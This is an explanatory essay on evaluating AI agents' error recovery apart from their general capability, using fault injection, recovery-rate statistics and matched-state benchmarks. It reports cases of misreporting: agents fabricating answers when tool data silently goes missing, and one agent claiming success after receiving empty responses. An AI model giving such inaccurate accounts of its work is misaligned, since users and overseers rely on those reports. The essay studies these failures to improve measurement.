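# Separating error-recovery skill from general capability in agent evaluations

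## What error recovery is and how it is usually scored

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools, such as a web browser, a database or a command line, and reading the results. In a task with many steps, most agents will eventually make a mistake or receive faulty input. Error recovery means correcting the error or working around it, and still completing the task. Evaluators want to measure this ability separately from an agent's general competence, which is harder than counting how often agents recover.

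Suppose a shop's support agent receives a request to change Maria Santos's delivery address. The agent searches the customer database, finds two people with that name, and writes the new address to the first record. The database correctly returns "update successful", but the agent has updated the wrong customer. The agent's trajectory is the recorded sequence of actions and results, from the search to its closing message. A clean run is an attempt that starts from the task's normal initial state, with no fault added by the evaluator. It can still contain errors like this one, because "clean" describes only the set-up.

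### The steps of recovery

To recover here, the agent has to notice that something is wrong, find the cause, correct the damage and finish the job. It might notice by reading the record back and seeing an unfamiliar email address. Its own notes would not help much, because an agent writes them from the same context that may already be wrong, as Jarmak (2026) warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. Jarmak advises taking proof of completion from the place where the effect occurred. The cause of the error is that the search returned two matches and the agent did not check which was right.

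Engineers had names for several forms of correction long before language models. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, lists three. Rollback returns the system to a saved earlier state. Compensation uses redundant information to remove the error, such as an old invoice that still shows the overwritten address. Rollforward moves the system to a new state that is free of the error. After any of these, the agent still has to update the right Maria Santos's record. An agent could also update that record without correcting the first one. The customer would be satisfied, but the other Maria Santos's parcels would go to the wrong address.

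In practice, these steps can happen at different times. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, collected 1,259 trajectories of agents working in browsers and desktop applications. They marked 1,403 errors, noting where each began and where the agent recognised and resolved it. In one flight search, the agent selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3, typed "SEA" there at step 4, recognised the problem at step 5 and got back to the airline's site at step 8. Recognition typically came about one step after the error. The time from recognition to repair varied much more, and the slowest repair came 78 steps after the error began.

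Agents resolved 725 of the 1,403 errors, but in 172 of those cases the annotators could not find a separate point where the agent recognized its error. For example, an agent might switch pointlessly between two product pages for a while and then choose the right product. The four steps are therefore a guide to what can go wrong, and an observer will not always see each of them.

Resolving errors and completing the task are also different outcomes. Among the 727 trajectories that contained errors, agents completed the task in 60.0% of cases when they resolved every error, 18.0% when they resolved some and 20.6% when they resolved none. Duan and colleagues call resolving a single error "self-recovery", but "correction" is a safer word because the task may still fail.

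*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) scored noticing, changing plan and recovery separately over 1,920 trials. The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model, which deliberates before it acts, and a non-reasoning model from the same family. The reasoning models noticed fewer problems, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. Recovery was about the same. Three pairs are too few to generalize about reasoning models, but a pass-or-fail score would not have shown these differences. They matter because an agent that never noticed the problem needs a different fix from one that noticed it but could not get round it.

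### Where errors come from, and whether they announce themselves

The wrong customer record is a natural error, meaning one the agent made unprompted. Natural errors are realistic but hard to study, because each agent faces different ones and someone has to find them afterwards. Duan and colleagues had two language models annotate every trajectory independently and three researchers check every annotation.

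Evaluators can instead inject a fault by inserting a failure or false result into the run. In the usual procedure, which *SSCBench* (2026) describes, the evaluator chooses a task and an agent, intervenes at a suitable tool call, records the trajectory that follows, and derives an outcome from it, such as whether the task succeeded or the false information spread. The evaluator then knows what went wrong and when. Most injected faults imitate a broken tool, but they can also imitate an agent's mistake. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports an experiment that replaces an argument with a wrong but correctly formatted one, much like a valid customer number belonging to the wrong customer, and compares the result with a clean run of the same task.

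Some errors come with a message, such as one saying that a service has timed out or a file is locked. Others are silent, meaning the result looks plausible but is wrong. Kraishan injected three faults that produced error messages (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) and one silent fault, in which the call succeeded but returned an altered value of the right type. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with error messages and 58.8% of trials with the silent fault. The second figure overstates their ability to detect silent faults a little, since they also reported problems in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked properly. The rates for the three faults with error messages were within a percentage point of one another, even though the faults required quite different responses, so the agents were mostly reacting to the error message.

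When a tool fails without reporting an error, an agent can give a wrong answer with confidence. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four agents in 2,100 runs with faults in files, databases and web services. In one run, a truncated read returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the answer was $48,750. Agents gave made-up or unsupported answers in 38.3% of the runs where part of the data was missing without notice. When the system explicitly denied permission, they mostly admitted they could not get the data.

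Silent errors also occur without evaluators introducing them. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a real collection of agent tools, attributes them to the whole chain from agent through wrapper and interface to tool, and cautions against always blaming the tool.

### Where the idea comes from

Fault injection is an old technique from dependable computing, the branch of engineering that deals with systems that must keep working when parts fail. Real faults are rare, so engineers cause them on purpose to see how the protective mechanisms behave. In *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993) traced whether each injected fault produced an error, whether the system detected it, and whether the system tolerated it. They had a separate category for errors that a system tolerated without detecting them.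 The field's main measure of success is coverage, which Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define as the probability that a protective technique works, given that the fault or error has occurred. The simplest estimate is successes divided by injections. Evaluators of agents use nearly the same fraction, but coverage usually describes a mechanism that engineers built to handle faults, whereas in a typical agent one language model does both the task and the repair.

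The study of error recovery also grew out of research on whether language models can correct themselves. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. On a sample of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. Accuracy rose only when the experimenters used the known correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. The models could not reliably tell whether they were right. In 2024 Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models specifically to self-correct. Agents also get outside feedback from their tools at nearly every step, unlike a model that only reviews its own answer. The 725 resolved errors that Duan and colleagues counted came from newer models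 with that feedback, so they describe a different situation more than they contradict the 2023 result. An agent that makes a silent error is partly back in the earlier situation, because it has no error message to react to.

### The two usual numbers

Most evaluations report some version of these:

- Clean success rate: the share of clean runs in which the agent completes the task. It serves as the measure of general capability on those tasks.
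- Raw recovery rate: the number of recoveries divided by the number of errors or faults the agent met, with no adjustment for the agent's skill or the difficulty of the errors.

An agent that completes 70 of 100 clean runs and recovers from 30 of 50 injected faults has a clean success rate of 70% and a raw recovery rate of 60%.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) illustrates the approach. Its experiments used 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. A program judges success from the final state of the system and ignores what the agent claims. If the task is to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob, the program checks for a confirmed reservation in Bob's name on the cheaper of the two flights. Gupta ran the tasks with and without faults. In the faulty setting, roughly one tool call in six went wrong through timeouts, rate-limit errors, partial data,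 changed formats or stale values.

The ReAct agent alternates between reasoning and acting, and the Reflexion agent adds a stage in which it reflects on its failures. Faults lowered ReAct's success by 7.5% and Reflexion's by 10.0%. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67.3%).

Gupta attributes the gap to ReAct's simpler retry logic, but the evidence for that is weak. If the faults are treated as independent, the difference is about 1.6 standard errors, which chance could produce fairly easily. The fault count also includes only explicit error responses. Partial data could make a task fail without being counted in the recovery rate, so the rate mostly describes explicit errors, which agents handle best. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are also several generations old. *ReliabilityBench* is therefore more useful as a template for evaluations than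 as evidence about current agents.

Other papers define the recovery rate differently, so their percentages should not be ranked against each other. Duan and colleagues divide resolved errors by all errors, whether or not the task succeeded, and get 51.7%. Kaynar and colleagues count runs, and report a correct final answer in 45.6% of them. Their denominator includes 118 runs in which the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault, so a few of the runs counted as recoveries contained no fault. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) counts departures from the route a human took through the same web task, and reports recovery from 36% of them for one agent and 31% for another. Some of these departures may be good alternatives rather than errors.

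### Why measure recovery separately

One reason to measure error recovery separately is to help choose an agent for long tasks. Suppose an agent makes an error at 1% of its steps, the errors are independent, and any uncorrected error ruins the task. It would complete a 20-step task without an error 82% of the time, but a 200-step task only 13% of the time. If it could recover from nine errors in ten, it would complete the 200-step task 82% of the time. Real errors are neither independent nor always fatal, but the outcome still depends more on recovery as tasks get longer. A clean success rate from short tasks gives a buyer little information about how well an agent recovers.

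Developers can use the measurement to decide what to train. Agents that overlook errors need practice at checking results, but that practice will do little for agents that see errors and cannot repair them. Simply telling agents to check their results may not work either. When Kraishan added a line to the prompt telling two models to check each tool result, detection did not measurably improve.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether recovery needs dedicated work or will improve as general models do. Duan and colleagues compared three models on a shared set of tasks where all three made errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 43.8% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 64.4%, which suggests that recovery improves along with general capability. But DeepSeek-V4, the best of the four agents that Kaynar and colleagues tested, still fabricated answers in 27.2% of the runs where data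 silently went missing. Raw recovery rates cannot settle the question, because a more capable agent can score higher without being better at recovery itself.

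## How general skill enters a raw recovery rate

A raw recovery rate averages over every error an agent met. It therefore depends on which errors those were, and on everything the agent had to do between making an error and finishing the task. If errors fall into kinds, the rate is a sum over the kinds:

recovery rate = Σ (share of errors × chance of correction × chance of finishing)

For each kind of error, the share is the fraction of the agent's errors that are of that kind. The chance of correction covers both repairing the error and working around it, and the chance of finishing is the probability that the agent then completes the task. An evaluator measuring recovery mainly wants to know the chance of correction, but general skill affects all three terms. A more capable agent makes a different mix of errors, has more of the knowledge needed to repair them, and completes more tasks after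 correcting an error.

### Finishing the task after a repair

Suppose two agents each repair 60% of their errors. After a repair, one finishes 90% of the tasks and the other finishes 50%. Their raw recovery rates are 54% and 30%. The entire 24-point gap comes from how well they do ordinary work after the repair, such as updating the correct Maria Santos's record after restoring the one changed by mistake.

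*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a benchmark of business spreadsheet work, includes an analysis of tasks in which the agent hit at least one error, such as a program crash or a wrong intermediate result. On financial models, MiniMax M2.5 fixed at least one error in 47% of those tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 50%. MiniMax then produced a fully correct spreadsheet in 9% of them, and Opus in 45%. Opus therefore recovers five times as often as MiniMax when recovery is judged by final results, but about equally often when it is judged by fixes.

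I would not put all of that down to finishing, though.

 

The "fixed at least one" measure gives full credit to an agent that makes six errors and repairs one. MiniMax ran into errors in 62–88% of tasks, depending on the category, against 16–67% for Opus, so it may well have had more errors left to fix. Leaving a second error unrepaired is a failure of recovery, but these figures don't distinguish it from a weakness at finishing tasks. Counting only runs in which the agent resolved every error avoids this problem. Even in such runs, the agents in Duan and colleagues' study completed only 60% of tasks.

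An agent that corrects more errors does not always finish more tasks. In *SecondChance* (2026), a recovery benchmark, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 43% of the errors in one set of tasks when it had a repair plan, and the open-weight Gemma-4-31B corrected 30%. But Gemma completed more recoveries, 24% compared with GPT's 19%.

### Which errors an agent makes

The mix of errors can push the rate the other way. Suppose two agents are equally good at repair: both fix 80% of easy errors and 20% of hard ones, and both finish the task after every fix. The weaker agent makes 50 easy errors and 40 hard ones, and recovers from 40 + 8 = 48 of the 90, or 53%. The stronger agent avoids most of the easy errors, so it makes only 5 easy ones and 25 hard ones, and recovers from 4 + 5 = 9 of the 30, or 30%.

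A user would still prefer the stronger agent, which leaves 21 errors unrepaired where the weaker one leaves 42. The weaker agent can have the higher recovery rate even when the stronger one is better at repairing both easy and hard errors. If the stronger agent fixed 90% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones, its overall rate would be 40%, still below the weaker agent's 53%. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

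*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports a pattern like this in school mathematics. Three models each answered 500 problems and then rechecked their wrong answers. DeepSeek-Chat got 94% right at first and corrected 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5 got 66% right and corrected 45 of 168 (27%), and Claude 3 Haiku got 70% right and corrected 43 of 148 (29%). Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. Most of DeepSeek's errors were in logic or in reading the problem.

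Li's explanation is that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so the gap between it and the other two models combined is about 1.3 standard errors. Each model classified its own errors, and Li doesn't give correction rates by type, so readers can't check whether the mix of error types accounts for the gap. The models are also old, and they had no tools to give them feedback.

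A weaker agent can also have the harder mix. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, gave nine models 224 tasks on replicas of four office services: Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. A language model then labelled the errors in about 4,000 runs. Recovery depended heavily on the kind of error:

- Execution errors, such as malformed commands and crashing code, were the most recoverable. Agents with the service's documentation recovered from 54.8% of them.
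- Choosing the wrong endpoint, meaning the wrong function of the service, was fatal. No run with this error passed.
- Incomplete execution, where the agent left part of the task undone, had a recovery rate of 0%. That is close to true by definition.

Llama 4 Scout, the lowest-scoring model, chose a wrong endpoint in 35.0% of its runs, and DeepSeek-V3.2, the highest-scoring, did so in 5.7%. The two hopeless categories account for about 27% of Llama's summed prevalence across all six categories and about 15% of DeepSeek's. This mix of errors would lower the weaker model's recovery rate, whereas the mix in Li's data may have raised it.

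So the bias has no fixed sign. The worked examples above, and a combination of them, show how far it can move. The two agents in each row are equally good at repair:

| What differs between the agents | Weaker agent's rate | Stronger agent's rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing only | 30% | 54% | +24 |
| Mix of errors only | 53% | 30% | −23 |
| Both | 27% | 27% | 0 |

No constant correction would work, because an evaluator would have to subtract 24 points from the stronger agent's recovery rate in one case, add 23 in another and leave the third unchanged. Equal rates can be as misleading as unequal ones, because two large effects can cancel each other out.

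### Knowledge that serves both the task and the repair

Even if agents faced the same errors and got no credit for finishing the task, general skill would still affect the recovery rate, because repairing a mistake often takes the same knowledge as doing the task correctly. The shop's support agent can restore the overwritten address if it knows that old invoices carry the customer's details. It would also use that knowledge in many tasks where nothing had gone wrong.

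Driving is a clear example. *GTAGym* (2026) tests agents in an environment based on missions from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. It reviewed 900 runs by six models for the first relevant error in each, and found a classifiable one in 565. An agent counted as having recovered if it was making progress again within ten decisions. GPT-6 Astra recovered in 65.7% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 49.3% and the other four models in 21.6–25.6%. The two GPT models also performed best on the tasks.

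This measure does not require the agent to complete the task, so skill at finishing tasks can explain little of the gap. The mix of errors might explain some of it, but 63.2% of the first errors concerned control, meaning how hard and how long to press a key, or how to adjust as the car and its target move. After overshooting a turn, an agent needs to brake in time and make small changes of direction to get back on the road, and the same skill would have kept it from leaving the road. The results are what one would expect whether Astra is simply a better driver or is better at recovery.

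*Agent-Diff* comes closer to isolating knowledge because it tested the same models with and without documentation for the service. With the documentation, recovery from parameter errors (wrong or badly structured inputs) rose by 21.3 percentage points, and recovery from reasoning failures by 20.8. In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to organise files in a Box "hub", a feature that Box opened to outside programs only in July 2025. Without the documentation, the agent tried an older feature called collections, got empty responses and then claimed success. With the documentation, it used the right functions and completed the task. The agent would not have learned that the hub functions existed just by being better at noticing errors.

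The documentation also changed which errors occurred, which confounds the comparison. For example, the share of runs with reasoning failures fell by 25.9 percentage points. If the documentation had only removed easy errors, the remaining errors would have been harder and the recovery rate would have fallen. The rate rose, so added knowledge, better finishing or both must have outweighed any such effect.

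Pysklo and colleagues also looked at what agents did after an error. Runs in which the agent looked up the correct value tended to score higher, and runs in which it repeated the failed action tended to score lower. These differences may have causes other than recovery skill. The researchers warn that harder tasks may produce both more recovery attempts and lower scores, that capable agents may use better strategies and also score higher for other reasons, and that some errors may both prompt a particular strategy and be harder to fix.

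Models do not always correct errors that they have the knowledge to catch. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models handle errors in their own output with how they handle errors from outside, and found that most models missed errors in their own text despite having that knowledge. On one set of mathematics problems, models produced 179.5% more "correction markers" (words such as "but" and "however" that tend to precede a change of mind) after outside errors than after their own. Part of this difference comes from how the errors were selected, since those taken from a model's own output were ones it had left uncorrected. But adding a correction marker could prompt a model to correct itself, which suggests that the models had the knowledge and were not using it. If so, some recovery skill remains to be measured after an evaluator has accounted for knowledge.

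Whether shared knowledge counts as a bias depends on the purpose of the evaluation. An evaluator who asks whether recovery is a separate ability has to hold that knowledge fixed, but a company that wants to know how an agent will cope with its own errors has no reason to remove its effect.

### What comparisons of agents' own errors can control

Most available recovery rates come from errors that agents made themselves. In data from Duan and colleagues, agents resolved 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) in OSWorld, a set of browser and desktop tasks, and 66 of 201 (32.8%) in a separate set of web tasks. The web tasks also involved a different model and a different way of operating the browser, so the 22-point gap cannot be attributed to any one of these three differences.

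The comparison of three models within OSWorld is better. Across all the OSWorld tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 65.9% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 resolved 60.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 45.6%. On the tasks where all three made errors, Sonnet 4.5 resolved 64.4%, Kimi 52.7% and Claude 3.7 43.8%. The two Claude rates fell by less than 2 points, but Kimi's fell by about 8, which cut its lead over Claude 3.7 from 15 points to 9. Much of that lead therefore came from differences in which tasks the models made errors on.

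When agents share tasks, the instructions, applications and overall difficulty are the same, but the errors can still differ. On one spreadsheet task, one agent might click the wrong cell while another misunderstands what the formula is for. Claude 3.7 also made more errors, about 1.9 per run across its OSWorld tasks, compared with 1.0 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Kimi. Restricting the comparison to tasks where all three models made errors also excludes tasks where only the weaker models did, which are probably easier.

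The counting rule also affects the rate, because Duan and colleagues count a new error when an agent repeats one it has already fixed. After recovering from one error, agents resolved 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of a different type. Duan and colleagues interpret this as agents reusing what worked before, though some types of error may also be easy to fix. In either case, an agent that repeatedly makes and fixes the same error can end up with a higher recovery rate than one that makes it only once.

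Sonnet 4.5's 20.6-point lead over Claude 3.7 is still informative because it was measured on shared tasks, so differences between tasks cannot explain it. Completing more tasks does not directly explain it either, because a resolved error counts even if the task fails. The lead could come from an easier mix of errors, greater knowledge or better recovery, and this comparison cannot separate them.

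The two web agents in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* had recovery rates close to their success rates. The agent that chose one step at a time had a 36% recovery rate and completed 38% of tasks. The agent that planned the whole task in advance had a 31% recovery rate and completed 36% of tasks. The researchers infer from this that recovery and task completion tend to go together.

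Two agents are too few to show that, and both ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the comparison hardly varies general knowledge. The two measures also overlap, because an agent counts as having recovered when a later action matches a later step on the human's route, and following that route is also a good way to complete the task. The step-by-step agent matched 82% of the human steps and the planning agent 58%.

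The same study's success rates are also inconsistent, because the site-by-site figures run from 2.5% to 13% and could not average to an overall rate of 36%. They add up to roughly the overall figures, so each may be a site's contribution to the total, but the study presents them as success rates for each site. Until this is resolved, the close match between success and recovery rates is weak evidence.

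One remedy is to sort errors by kind and compare agents within each kind. This gives the right answer in the worked example, since both agents fix 80% of easy errors and 20% of hard ones. In practice, the answer depends on who or what sorts the errors. *AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) classified the first errors of phone-operating agents. Human reviewers put 4 of 22 errors by Gemini Flash in the "stagnation" class, which covers repeating an action that has already failed. An automatic pipeline, working on a larger set, put 55 of 72 there.

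The same pipeline found 70% of the errors that human reviewers had marked for one weak model, Qwen3-VL-2B, but only 38% for Mobile-Agent-v3-32B. Lim and colleagues think that weaker agents make more obvious errors. They tuned the pipeline to avoid false alarms and accepted that it would miss errors, which suits collecting test cases. Missing errors would be a serious flaw when measuring a recovery rate, because the missed errors might be easier or harder to recover from than the ones found.

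### Questions to settle before comparing two rates

Before calling a difference in rates a difference in recovery skill, an evaluator should be able to answer these:

- Did the agents face the same errors? If each made its own, the evaluator should at least publish the number of errors per run and the recovery rate for each kind. Starting every agent from one recorded error state avoids the problem.
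- Does a recovery require a completed task or only a correction? It helps to report both, along with how often each agent completes the same tasks when nothing has gone wrong.
- Could each agent carry out the repair if someone simply asked for it? In the shop example, the evaluator could ask the agent to copy the first Maria Santos's old address from an invoice into the record. If the agent cannot do that on request, its failure to recover may have nothing to do with noticing the error or changing course.
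- Could any agent have repaired the error? Nobody can unsend an email to the wrong customer, and an agent whose few errors are mostly of this sort will have a low rate whatever its skill.
- Would the method of finding errors miss more of one agent's errors than another's?
- Are there enough errors? The best agents supply the fewest. With 30 errors and a true recovery rate of 30%, chance alone moves the measured rate by up to about 16 points either way in 95% of samples. Halving that range takes 120 errors, which for a model as accurate as Li's DeepSeek means 2,000 problems instead of 500.

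## Starting every agent from the same error

In a matched-state comparison, every agent starts from the same error. The evaluator records an error state, meaning the environment and history right after an error, and has each agent continue from there. For the shop's support agent, the evaluator would copy the database just after the agent overwrote the wrong Maria Santos's address, then give each new agent that copy and the transcript so far. This rules out easier errors as the reason one agent does better than another. The better agent could still be ahead because it knows more or is better at finishing tasks, since each agent does all the work after the handover itself.

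### Building a shared error state

GUI-RobustEval is a benchmark of this kind for agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, describe how they built it:

1. Collect failed trajectories. The researchers gathered about 1,500 from 12 agents attempting OSWorld tasks.
2. Find the root cause. Human experts marked the action where each failure began and assigned it one or more of 11 error types.
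3. Repair unrelated mistakes. If the agent had made some other error before the root cause, the experts corrected it.
4. Recreate the state. A program starts from a saved copy of the machine and replays the corrected steps, the wrong step, and then 0, 1, 3 or 5 of the steps that followed. That last number is the error depth.
5. Verify the replay. Human annotators confirmed that the replay reproduced the intended state.
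6. Translate the history. Agents record their actions in different formats, so the researchers stored each step as a short summary with executable code, and converted it into each agent's own format at test time.
7. Hand over. The new agent receives the converted history and continues the task. The limit is 50 steps, including the replayed ones.
8. Score the continuation. One score is the share of cases where the agent recognises the error in its first thought after the handover. The other is the share where it completes the task.

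In one task, the agent has to record processor activity for 30 seconds and save it to a file on the desktop. The original agent's command saved the file in the home folder, possibly because the agent assumed the terminal was already in the desktop folder. An agent that takes over at depth 0 gets the machine right after this command. At greater depths, it also inherits whatever the original agent did next while believing the file was in the right place.

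The benchmark has 1,216 test cases. If each error appears at all four depths, there are only 304 different errors, so the benchmark provides less evidence than it would with 1,216 different errors.

The third step makes the states a little artificial, because a real agent that has made one serious error has often made others. But without this step, an agent might fix the error under study and then fail because of an older one that nobody had noticed.

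The choice of depth also affects how much evidence of the error the agent has. Annotators marked the earliest step at which the root cause became identifiable in 300 failed trajectories, and some errors surfaced only after several steps. An agent that takes over at depth 0 may therefore see no sign of the error, while one that takes over at depth 5 has more evidence but also more to undo.

Verification matters because two states can look the same but behave differently. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the example of a hidden configuration file that changes while the screenshot stays the same. To test whether two states match, they run the same actions from both and compare the outcomes. They also replay each trajectory several times and keep it only if the task succeeds every time. Bu and colleagues removed some causes of drift in advance by switching off automatic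 updates and notifications.

Replay seems to be easier on the command line. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) rebuilt 708 partial runs of software-repair tasks by rerunning their recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment, and the return codes matched in 707. Return codes show whether a command succeeded but not everything it changed.

Any such filter also removes tasks that don't replay reliably, so a benchmark built this way will contain few tasks involving live websites or shared documents, where recovery may be hardest.

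None of these steps establishes that the error can still be repaired, which *SecondChance* checks separately.

### General skill after a shared start

These are the results for GUI-RobustEval, averaged over three runs. The depth columns give the share of cases in which the agent completed the task. Jedi-7B is a small model that finds the right place on the screen to click, and here it carries out GPT 5.1's plans. Bu and colleagues trained the two RoTS models on examples of recovery.

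| Agent | Noticed the error | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Fall from depth 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 33.9% | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 52% |
| GPT 5.1 with Jedi-7B | 34.6% | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 48% |
| Qwen3-VL-Flash | 63.9% | 54.9% | 44.6% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 42% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4% | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | not given | 5.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% | 1.3% | 75% |
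| GUI-Owl-7B | 5.9% | 28.7% | 15.6% | 8.1% | 10.4% | 64% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | not given | 48.1% | 38.7% | 30.0% | 25.0% | 48% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 38.0% | 39.6% | 34.2% | 27.8% | 23.3% | 41% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 46.3% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 23.3% | 19.0% | 53% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3% | 45.5% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% | 43% |
| RoTS-7B | 51.9% | 43.5% | 36.6% | 30.1% | 26.7% | 39% |
| RoTS-32B | 58.8% | 49.7% | 41.8% | 36.5% | 33.2% | 33% |

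The fall is a proportion of the depth-0 score. Bu and colleagues report a fall of 53% for OpenCUA-32B, but their scores of 45.5% and 25.9% give 43%.

The first two rows show that matching the error state does not remove the effect of general skill. The same model does the planning in both, and it noticed the error about equally often (33.9% and 34.6%). With Jedi doing the clicking, it completed 55.8% of the tasks at depth 0, compared with 23.4% without. Both set-ups faced the same errors, so differences in the errors can't explain the 32-point gap. Most of it presumably comes from the ability to click on the right thing, which an agent needs for every desktop task, even when nothing has gone wrong.

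The gap is also roughly a constant ratio. The version with Jedi succeeded 2.4 times as often at depth 0 and between 2.5 and 2.7 times as often at the other depths, so the two success rates fell by similar proportions, 48% with Jedi and 52% without. In percentage points, the version with Jedi lost more than twice as much (26.7 against 12.2) because it started from a higher success rate.

Dividing by the depth-0 score therefore removes most of the difference in clicking skill, at least for this pair. The resulting proportional fall measures how much worse an agent does when it inherits an older error, not how well it recovers overall. An agent that completed 10% of tasks at both depth 0 and depth 5 would show no fall, but it wouldn't be good at recovering.

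The noticing score is closer to a pure measure of recovery, but it covers only one step. The judge, Qwen3-VL-Plus, also has the highest noticing score in the table, which could reflect bias toward its own outputs. In a check of 200 samples from three agents, including Qwen3-VL-Plus, people agreed with the judge in 96–97% of cases.

A bigger limitation is that the score covers only the agent's first thought. Bu and colleagues call awareness a prerequisite for recovery, but averaged over the four depths, GPT 5.1 with Jedi noticed only 34.6% of errors and still completed 40.3% of tasks. GUI-Owl-7B noticed 5.9% and completed 15.7%. These agents must have noticed some errors later, or worked around them without mentioning them.

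Because every agent faced the same set of errors, the benchmark also allows a fairer comparison of which errors are hard to recover from. Averaged across agents, the success rate was 45.4% after typing errors, 43.1% after clicks on the wrong button or menu item, and 12.7% after work on the wrong file, column or other target, the category closest to updating the wrong Maria Santos. The rate was 11.1% for the rarest category, failing to stop when the task was already finished or impossible, but only 13 recorded errors had that label.

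Most agents did better on GUI-RobustEval at depth 0 than on ordinary OSWorld tasks. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 35.2% of OSWorld tasks from the start and 55.1% of GUI-RobustEval cases at depth 0, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B went from 27.3% to 39.6%. At depth 0 the agent inherits steps that experts have checked and corrected, so part of the task is already done. The set of tasks is also different, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't measure the effect of the errors.

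To measure how much an error hurts performance, each agent would need a second handover at the same point with the wrong step corrected. GUI-RobustEval may already include this, because Bu and colleagues describe depth 0 in two incompatible ways. When they explain how they built the benchmark, they say the program has already replayed the wrong step at depth 0. When they describe the experiments, they call depth 0 the "verified-correct prefix only", so nothing would have gone wrong yet. I think the first description is more likely to be right, because it is part of a detailed procedure and they call every score a post-error success rate. If the second is right, the depth-0 column is a control without an error, and the GPT 5.1 pair shows a gap in ordinary skill at that depth. The deeper columns would still support the main point, since the gap persists there.

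### When the clean and recovery scores cover different tasks

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a benchmark that used an earlier, simpler version of the procedure. Letta, a company that builds agents, had the small model gpt-4o-mini attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. It kept the failed runs and started five other models from the states those runs left behind. This version had no step for marking the root cause or repairing unrelated mistakes, so a state could contain any number of errors.

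The five models averaged 26.3% in the original Terminal-Bench setting and 11.2% in recovery, and their ranking changed. Claude 4 Sonnet came first in the original setting with 34.8% but third in recovery, while GPT-5 scored only 20.2% in the original setting but came first in recovery. Letta concluded that recovery is a capability distinct from performance in fresh states. The workshop paper that followed, *Recovery-Bench*, calls resilience to polluted context "a distinct metric". These models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the argument based on them still matters.

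The two averages may not cover the same tasks. The recovery tasks are ones that gpt-4o-mini failed, which leaves out the easiest. Letta says the clean scores come from the original setting but doesn't say that it recalculated them for the failed tasks alone. If it didn't, some of the drop would have appeared even if the models had started those tasks from scratch.

How much depends on how many tasks gpt-4o-mini solved, and the announcement doesn't give that figure. Suppose it solved a share q of all the tasks, and that another model with clean score c would solve all of those too. That model's clean score on the remaining tasks would be:

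clean score on failed tasks = (c − q) / (1 − q)

With c at 26.3% and q at 10%, this gives 18.1%, so the choice of tasks would account for about 8 of the 15 points lost. With q at 17%, it gives 11.2%, and the choice of tasks would account for the whole drop. These are upper limits, because the other models would probably have failed a few of the tasks that gpt-4o-mini solved. Still, the choice of tasks could explain most of the 57% relative decrease that Letta reports.

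Selection alone is very unlikely to explain the change in order. Claude's clean lead over GPT-5 was 14.6 points. For selection to reverse it, gpt-4o-mini would have had to solve at least that share of the tasks, and Claude would have had to solve nearly all of those tasks while GPT-5 solved almost none. GPT-5's clean score looks low for that model, so something about the clean set-up may have held it back. The reversal could also be due to chance, since the announcement gives neither the number of tasks nor margins of error. I would treat the reversal as a reason to run a better test, rather than as proof of a separate capability.

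A better test would also run every model from the start on exactly the tasks in the recovery set. It would include a handover without an error too, because taking over a half-finished job is difficult in itself. *ContinuityBench* interrupted agents partway through tasks from three benchmarks and then resumed the same work from the live state. Average success fell from 41.7% to 28.0%, although the interruption was the only change. Part of the loss probably comes from runs in which the resumed agent received no account of the earlier work. Even so, a recovery test without an error-free handover for comparison could mistake trouble with handovers for trouble with errors.

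### How much of the history to show

Letta also varied what the new agent received:

- Environment only: the files and system as the failed run left them, with no account of how they got that way.
- Environment and summary: the same state, with a summary of the earlier actions.
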